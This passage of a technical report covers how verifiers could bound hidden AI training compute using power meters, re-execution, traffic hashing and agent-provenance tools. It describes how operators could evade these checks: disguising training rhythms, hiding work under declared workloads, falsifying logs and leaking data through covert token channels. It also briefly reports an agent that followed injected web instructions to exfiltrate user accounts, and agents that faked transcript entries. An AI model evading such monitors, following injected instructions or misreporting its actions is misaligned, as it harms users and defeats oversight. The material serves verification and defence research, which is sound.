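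However, they wouldn't all fit in the five seconds left. The A100 runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed, so γ is 2 and the capacity limit is (1 − ½) × 2 = 1. The bound is the smaller number, 1. The meter reading therefore can't rule out that an operator who declares half the chip's capacity also ran as many hidden operations as the whole chip could perform in the declared format.

When the declared work fills the chip, h is 1 and no capacity is left for undeclared work. If no work is declared, the chip has ample free capacity, but only the uncertain overhead can hide the energy that undeclared work uses, which limits that work to 0.26 of C. The worst case is at the intermediate value of h where the energy and capacity limits are equal. For the A100, this value is 0.42 and the bound is 1.16.

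This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all take their most favourable values for the operator at once, which may be impossible. The 0.51 picojoules also comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. To see how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did hidden 8-bit work. The most they hid was 0.41 of C, in a case where the formula gives 0.72. The worst case for this chip and meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of C, and a meter alone gives only a weak bound on the amount of work.

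### What re-execution adds

Re-execution can tighten the energy limit. The verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware with the same data and measures the energy used. The operator can then no longer benefit from the difference between r_high and r_low, apart from any remaining difference between the two sets of hardware. The table shows how the limit falls as Kimpson and colleagues add this and other conditions cumulatively.

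| Condition | Largest hidden work, as a multiple of C |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-executes the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured transformer workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip has the overhead of one already in use, not of a cold one | 0.059 |

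The verifier needs to know the clock speed, because otherwise the operator could have run the chip at a different voltage than the verifier did. The researchers estimate that this alone changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. The bound would then be about 1, hardly better than without re-execution. No deployable method yet gives a verifier the clock speed of an untrusted chip, though an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

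The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the energy per operation differs by only 0.05 picojoules between the operator's and the verifier's hardware. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which is consistent with this assumption. The difference could be larger with other accelerators, and a difference of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound to about 0.54.

The biggest remaining drop depends on an assumption about the hidden work that the verifier can't check. Kimpson and colleagues found in measurements that layers of a real language model, run in 8-bit arithmetic, used about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much.

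Even a bound of 0.059 can allow a lot of hidden computation. At peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 A100s perform about 8.1 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. If each had its own meter and the bound applied to each separately, the hidden work could reach 4.8 × 10²² operations, nearly five times the level at which the draft treaty would require approval for a training run. With a bound of 1.16, it could reach 9.4 × 10²³, just below the level at which the treaty would prohibit a training run.

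The whole calculation assumes that the declared work ran at all, and re-execution also supports this assumption. Baker and colleagues divide this check into whether a declaration is faithful and whether it is unique. A declaration is faithful if running the declared work gives the claimed results, and unique if the operator could not in practice have produced a faithful declaration without running the work.

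The verifier tests faithfulness by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the declared work. Suppose an operator declares a training run and saves the model at 1,001 points, which divide the run into 1,000 segments. The verifier starts from one saved model, runs the declared code on the declared data up to the next save point, and checks that the result approximately matches the model saved there. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The operator has to commit to all the saved models before the verifier chooses segments, because otherwise it could repair a segment after learning that it would be checked.

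Rerunning segments doesn't show that the declared history is the only possible one, because an operator could construct a false history that also reruns correctly. Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations to meet constraints, such as that training code has the structure of gradient descent and that a model used for large-scale inference has a declared training history. Counting the operator's chips and hours can also put an upper bound on the computing power that was available to construct a false history.

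A rerun may still give the wrong figure for the amount of work done. Chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that reports 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that overstates how much it recalculates may be able to use the spare capacity for something else. Re-execution also needs a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

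A successful rerun doesn't show that the operator declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to address this by hashing all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If the operator can show that its declared workloads account for that traffic, the verifier has reason to think that no other work ran. The scheme doesn't address whether the declared work was allowed.

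### Checking the rhythm of a facility

The monitor on the H200 needed a probe on the GPU. In the companion study of datacentre power, Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that looks for the rhythm of training steps, which occur about once a second. Most of the method deals with tracking that rhythm as it changes speed. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours.

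The detector divides a five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then searches for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies, with a penalty for each jump from one frequency to another. Training produces strong variation at a frequency that persists across frames and changes slowly, so the path can follow it. Power also varies a lot during inference, but no strong frequency persists.

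In simulations with a steady rhythm, a simpler test for a peak at one frequency found 98% of training runs. When the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles a second, the simpler test found only 23%, while the path-following detector found all of them. Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step often defeated the path-following detector within five minutes. This variation didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the version that was hardest to detect needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss, and another version needed 267% more. It is unknown whether a large model would need a similar amount of extra computation.

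Like the H200 monitor, the detector needs a clean reference to set its threshold. Operators may install equipment that smooths the facility's power to help the electricity grid, and this equipment could also remove the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The verifier would then need a second meter between the equipment and the chips.

If the declaration permits fine-tuning or small training runs, the detector will find their rhythms too. The verifier would have to work out which run a rhythm belongs to and how large that run is. It would need the total energy to estimate the size, so the weak bound from the A100 measurements would apply again.

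### When the code changes every day

A signature check suits a cluster that serves a few models around the clock, since the same work goes on for weeks. Research is much less regular. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. Most jobs ended within tens of minutes. Small jobs were the most numerous, but large ones took up most of the GPU time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found a similar pattern in 7,399 jobs on another GPU cluster, where 95% of jobs requested a single GPU and about a quarter finished in under ten minutes.

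Kimpson's reference contained about 1.4 hours of recordings for three declared workloads, about half an hour each. If researchers started 100 new kinds of job a day, recording each for half an hour would take 50 GPU-hours, which a large cluster could spare. The delay would be harder to accept, because each recording run lasted about 14 minutes, longer than many jobs take to finish, and a reliable reference needs several days. An inspector would also have to look at the new code before every recording. Kimpson didn't test how much the reference would have to grow as the number of workloads increased.

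The verifier could use broader categories, for example by recording a variety of small training runs as one declared workload. But the reference would then include training, so the monitor would have to accept it. This is the same silent failure as before, except that the inspectors have caused it deliberately. If an operator declares the five runs of the learning-rate search and secretly adds a sixth, the sixth trace will look just like the declared ones because it comes from the same kind of work.

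A timetable would help more than a signature. The operator could declare which chips each run will use, when it will start and how many steps it will take. The sixth run would then show up as training on a chip that should have been idle or doing something else. But research rarely follows a timetable. On the *SAKURAONE* cluster, most failures seem to have come early in a job, before it had used much GPU time. Researchers also stop runs that are going badly and start others, so an honest operator would have to amend its declarations often. An operator allowed to amend them after the fact could also write them to fit whatever the meter recorded.

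Low utilisation makes this worse. On the same cluster, small jobs used little of the GPU most of the time, often because they were preparing data or waiting for files. The operator could declare such a job truthfully and still have a lot of capacity left for hidden work. In the A100 calculation, the meter limited hidden work least when the declared work used 42% of the chip. A fully occupied chip would be easier to verify, but a rule against idle chips would make researchers waste computing power.

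Re-execution works better on new code than signatures do, because the verifier doesn't need to have seen a job before. If the operator files hashes of each job's code, data and settings when the job starts, the verifier can later rerun a sample. Rerunning 1% of the work would take about 1% more computing power. But the verifier would need access to the company's most sensitive code. Some jobs also depend on things outside the cluster, such as a website that an AI agent read, so the operator would have to save copies of those too.

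The verifier might concentrate on large jobs, since they account for most of the GPU time, and that is reasonable for a rule about large training runs. But if it checks only the jobs that make up 80% of the time on 1,000 H100s, the unchecked 20% is equivalent to 200 chips working full time, or more than 12 of the 16-chip clusters that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. For a rule about research, those small jobs may matter most, because researchers can first show that a new training method works in an experiment that takes an afternoon.

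## Linking measurements to software and agent records

A data centre's software records much of what a verifier struggles to infer from a hardware trace. The scheduler stores a name for each job, the researcher's program contains the learning rate, and if an AI agent started the job, its prompt may state the purpose. An alternative to inferring this information is to keep the records and link them to the hardware measurements, so that activity on a chip can be matched to a job, a program and a request.

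### The chain of identifiers

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to find the best learning rate, and the agent submits five runs to search for it. The agent's software gives the researcher's prompt a request number. The agent replies with a tool call, a structured instruction for its software to run a command, and the tool call gets its own number. The command submits a script to the scheduler, which assigns a job number. When chips become free, the scheduler starts a container (an isolated package holding a program and the software it needs) on one of its machines. That machine's operating system assigns a number to the program's process, which launches GPU kernels.

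To trace a GPU kernel back to the prompt, the verifier has to follow all these identifiers in reverse. Each link can fail in ordinary use, without any deception.

| Step | Identifier | How the link often gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | Launch number and time | One launch serves many requests |
| Process | Process number | The operating system reuses numbers, and containers have their own numbering |
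| Container | Container number | A shared server keeps running while its users change |
| Scheduled job | Job number | The scheduler starts the process, perhaps hours after the request |
| Code version | Version number or hash | Somebody edits the files without saving a new version |
| Agent action | Tool-call number | The command starts other programs that the agent's log omits |
| Prompt | Request number | The model runs on another machine, which numbers requests separately |

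The same process may be number 7 inside its container and 48,213 on the host, so a log has to record which numbering it uses. Version numbers also don't always identify the code that ran. If the agent changes the learning rate in its working folder before each run without saving a new version, all five job records will contain the same version number. The scheduler can distinguish the runs by hashing the files and settings when each job starts.

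Researchers have proposed formats for storing such chains. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) combines agents, tools and scientific workflows in one graph. In its example, an agent controls a 3D printer, and the graph links each decision to the simulation scores the agent used. The format can also store hardware telemetry and scheduling data, though the example's diagram omits them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer for running agents, records the path from a model call through tools and system calls to any human decision, and marks missing evidence. The paper does not claim that these links explain why an agent acted.

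### Matching prompts to processes

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that connects an agent's conversation with what the agent does to its machine. The paper calls the distance between the two a semantic gap. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating-system kernel when chosen events occur.

Agents normally exchange encrypted messages with their models. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library, where it can copy outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. Other probes record system calls, such as those that open files, start programs or connect to other computers. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

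AgentSight then uses three clues to join the conversation to the events:

- ancestry, meaning that the agent's process started the process in question, directly or through others
- time, meaning that the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response
- matching arguments, such as a filename or web address that appears in both the response and the system call

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the request. In one test, the researchers asked an agent to build a program whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In three programming tasks, each run three times, AgentSight added 0.4 to 4.9% to the running time, with an average of 2.9%.

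Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together "definitively" establish causes, which is probably too strong. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a more cautious tool that links an agent's command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, the tool could link the command to that process, an error they call false uniqueness.

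Gaps in a record make this error more likely. ExecWeave's portable version checks for new processes at intervals. It missed 12 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and all 30 when it checked every half second. It also increased running time by at least 62% in every test. Tools that respond to each event as it happens, such as AgentSight, should miss less. *Agent-Warden* (2026) records processes and file access in the operating-system kernel, including short-lived processes that outlast the agent's own log entry, and adds 0.2 to 3.5% overhead.

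A complete list of processes can still be too coarse. When Wong and Chen tried their tool on a group of agents sharing one program, all three links it made between agents and processes led to the same process, so the process number alone could not identify which agent had acted.

### Labels that survive a delay

Time and ancestry are poor clues to a job's origin when the job waits in a queue. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which gives the attacker control of the machine. AgentSight cannot connect the script to the conversation because cron is not a descendant of the agent and an hour is far longer than AgentSight's half-second window.

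AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a label and attaches it to the thread that sent the prompt. Child processes inherit the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does a process that later opens or runs the file. Data sent through a network socket passes the label on in a similar way. In the test, the label passed from the agent to the script, then to the program that cron started, and then to the connection with the attacker. AgentLoupe also traced an instruction that one agent session left in a file and another session later followed.

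AgentLoupe's extra tracking can slow tasks more. On one machine, AgentLoupe slowed two programming tasks by 8.0% and 7.7%, compared with 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight. Both slowed a third task by 4.5%.

Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels are wrong. Labels can spread too far. For example, if an agent fixes a typo in a settings file that a whole team uses, every later job that reads the file could receive the agent's label, including jobs that people designed and started. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt a fresh label with a pointer to the old one, but a scheduled training job may contain no new prompt. Labels can also get lost if data moves by a route the tool does not follow. Under a limit on automated research, labels that spread too far would overstate the agents' share of the work and lost labels would understate it, and nobody can correct the total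 without knowing the error rates.

A research scheduler also differs from cron in that it often starts jobs on another machine. AgentLoupe stores its labels in tables in one machine's operating-system kernel, so the scheduler would have to copy a label into the job's record for it to reach the other machine.

### Reaching the GPU

As published, neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe records GPU activity. Their probes monitor system calls, but a program normally launches a GPU kernel without making one, because the driver lets it write commands directly to the GPU's queue.

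*eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) attaches eBPF probes to functions in CUDA, Python, PyTorch and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The probes record launches, memory allocations and messages without changing the researcher's program, and NVML adds each process's GPU use. If eACGM attributed a launch to a process that AgentLoupe had labelled, a verifier could trace the launch back to a prompt. Neither paper tests this combination.

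Xu, Xie and Chen built their tool to find faults. They trained GPT-2 on two machines with six GPUs each, introduced faults, and tried to detect them from the readings. Accuracy ranged from 65% for competition for a GPU to 85% for network problems. With about five normal samples for each faulty one, a detector that labelled every sample normal would have scored about 83%. Interpreting the readings is much harder than recording which process launched a GPU kernel, even when the system is honest.

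*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. Each time a program launches a GPU kernel, the tool records a hash of the kernel's code, the number of threads, and the exact place in the host program that launched it. A verifier can compare these with a list of the launches allowed from that place. In the paper's example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that rarely reports obstacles. A separate list for each place in the program would reveal this swap, which a single list of approved kernels would miss.

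On a small NVIDIA board, WarpGuard made AI inference 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and up to 120 times slower when it traced every branch inside each GPU kernel. Most of the slowdown came from general-purpose tracing software, so a recorder built for the purpose might be much faster. A harder problem for AI research is that WarpGuard needs its list in advance, while PyTorch can compile new GPU kernels as a program runs. With the prototype, a person also has to do the comparison with the list.

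If the work runs in a virtual machine, tracing can be done from outside it. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) follows each request from a virtual GPU through the host's driver to the hardware by recording events only on the host. *gpu_ext* (2025) runs eBPF programs on the GPU and lets them share data with the host's driver, which could help keep the GPU and host records together. In *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025), a tool that combined host readings with GPU events found the cause of slow responses 81 to 88% of the time. These tools address the weak semantic gap, since the engineers who use them trust the machines they monitor.

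### Batches and work on several machines

An agent's prompt leads to two kinds of GPU work: the jobs the agent starts and the inference that produces its decisions. The inference is harder to trace because the model usually serves many users at once. If it decodes 16 requests together, each large matrix multiplication is a single kernel launch that processes 16 rows of data, one for each request. Only one of those rows may belong to the agent. An 800-token answer takes about 800 of these decoding passes, and the other requests in the batch change during that time.

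The serving software can log which request occupied each row in each pass, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the work among requests. Dividing it equally is simple but ignores the extra attention computation that a long conversation requires. Servers may also keep the results of one user's prefill and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so an agent can benefit from work recorded under somebody else's request. A figure such as the share of computing power that agents used for research would depend partly on these accounting rules.

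*Mycroft* (2025) notes that tracing tools for large training runs commonly collect data only on the local machine, so linking activity across machines requires separate records. *NIXT* (2026) uses NCCL's records of communication between GPUs, and collecting them slowed training by less than 2% on systems of 16 to 2,048 GPUs. The largest set of records, from a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, shrank from 17.7 gigabytes to 0.67 gigabytes when NIXT stored it in a database. Such records could help a verifier work out which processes trained a model together, but not who requested the training.

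When an agent and its model run on different machines, a request number recorded on both can link their logs. Wong and Chen point out that a shared number shows that two entries concern the same request, but not that one event caused the other. If the model belongs to an outside company, the agent's owner can record only the messages sent to the model and received from it.

### Hashing the traffic at the edge

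All of these records come from inside the data centre. The traffic-hashing scheme described earlier (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*) instead starts from a device on the wires connecting the data centre to the outside world.

Each hash covers a fixed number of network packets, say 150. Suppose each packet carries one token, and the cluster sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If an auditor challenges that hash, the operator sends both prompts and the relevant parts of both answers to a secure facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches, the auditor has good reason to believe that the cluster did this work.

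The auditor can check a random sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The operator has to keep everything, because the auditor might check any hash. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sending each token in its own packet, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would require at most about 1,260 petabytes of storage a year. The disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

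To produce exactly the same tokens in the second run, the facility needs to know which requests shared a batch, which versions of the GPU kernels ran, how the operator divided the model between chips, and which random numbers were used. A verifier needs much of the same information to trace a prompt to a GPU kernel. A false batch record could change the rounding in the second run and therefore the answer, so an operator who expects challenges has a reason to keep accurate records.

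The hashes do not cover activity that stays inside the data centre. An agent there can consult a model on the next rack, start training runs and read their results without sending anything through the device. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop an operator from exporting the results of undeclared work, and suggest taps on the internal links as a further defence.

This protects large results much better than small ones. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of ordinary output, using the small variations that a rerun has to tolerate. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly reproducible inference would largely close this channel, but the operator could still send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures and encoding information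 in when each answer breaks off. Three bits are enough to report which of five learning rates worked best. A researcher who saw the results inside the building could also remember them after leaving.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device. The authors of the design expect a small demonstration to be cheap, because suitable components already exist.

### False entries that hardware could contradict

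The most useful records are also the easiest for the operator to falsify, as with monitoring code placed inside a guest. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries they watch as tamper-proof. That may be true for an agent with limited privileges, but the owner of a machine can remove the probes or edit their output. The owner can also tamper with AgentLoupe's labels and WarpGuard's launch records. Sending the verifier a hash of the log every minute would prevent the operator from rewriting old entries, but the operator could still write false ones.

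Hardware measurements can expose a false entry if the work it describes would look different on the chip from the work that actually ran. A current probe may show that a supposedly idle GPU was training, or that a job listed as inference contained optimiser steps. It can also help check times and quantities. If the log records 1,000 training steps but the current dips 4,000 times in the same rhythm, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy, though it could arise because some programs split one update into several parts.

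Physical limits rule out some log entries. Suppose an entry has one H200 training a 40-billion-parameter model at 16,384 tokens a second. At six operations per parameter for each token, that would take 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twice the chip's peak speed even in 8-bit arithmetic. An entry that understates the work is harder to disprove, because the operator can blame long training steps on inefficient software.

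Entries with no effect on the hardware are the hardest to check. The operator can falsify the learning rate, the subject of the training text or the wording of a prompt without changing the electrical current in any way the verifier could rely on. The operator can also list an agent's job under a researcher's name, and a limit on automated research would depend on that entry. Even an honest log may leave it unclear whether the research was automated, for example if an agent designs an experiment and a person copies and runs the command.

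Independent logs can expose falsehoods that hardware measurements cannot. For example, a separate record of the programs that started would have contradicted the faked transcript entries that METR found. This check works when the agents do not control every log. An operator with its own data centre may control all the logs, so agreement between them proves little unless the verifier holds at least one.

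### A record of one night

The following record is for an imaginary server with eight H200s. The verifier has a current probe on each GPU and holds hashes of the traffic at the edge of the data centre. The operator supplies its logs. "Measured" means that the verifier's own instruments recorded the entry, and "inferred" means that the verifier concluded it from those measurements. "Declared" means that the entry rests on the operator's logs, even if the operator's software measured it. Wong and Chen grade a finding by its weakest supporting link, and the same rule suits this record. The statement that a certain prompt led to the training on GPU 3 is therefore only declared, although the verifier measured a trace of the training itself.

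| Field | Entry | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic, 22:31 | One hash | Measured | Device at the edge of the data centre |
| Prompt | "Find the best learning rate" | Declared | The text matches the 22:31 hash, so it entered the data centre; only the agent's log shows that the agent received it |
| Agent's own inference | Share of the serving cluster's work | Unknown | The operator kept no record of the batches |
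| Who started the jobs | An AI agent | Declared | Tool-call number in the job records |
| Scheduled jobs | Five, submitted at 22:40 and started at 01:10 | Declared | Scheduler's log; the start time fits the current |
| GPUs 1–5: current | Strong variations from 01:10 to 03:10, with a dip about once a second | Measured | Current probes |
| GPUs 1–5: workload class | Training | Inferred | The dips resemble optimiser steps |
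| GPUs 1–5: steps | About 7,200 on each | Inferred | Number of dips |
| Model | 4 billion parameters | Declared | Job settings; the dips are long enough for a model of this size |
| Code version | The same for all five jobs | Declared | Hashes filed at the start; re-execution could test them |
| Learning rates | Five different values | Declared | Job settings |
| Stated purpose | Tuning a medical assistant | Declared | Researcher's note |
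| Other uses of the results | None listed | Unknown | The runs could also be a baseline for a cheaper way to train general-purpose models |
| GPU 6: current | The same pattern from 01:30 to 02:10 | Measured | Current probe |
| GPU 6: workload class | Training | Inferred | The dips resemble optimiser steps |
| GPU 6: scheduled job | None; idle all night | Declared | Scheduler's log, which conflicts with the current |
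| GPU 6: model, code and who started the work | No entry | Unknown | No log covers it |
| GPUs 7–8: workload class | Idle | Inferred | Almost no variation in the current |

The activity on GPU 6 needs an explanation. The operator may have hidden a run, or an engineer may have tested a repair without using the scheduler. If the operator says the run tested a sixth learning rate and hands over the code, data and settings, the verifier can rerun the job and check whether it produces about 2,400 steps in 40 minutes. If it does, the model and code change from unknown to declared. Who started the run also changes to declared, but the rerun can't test that.
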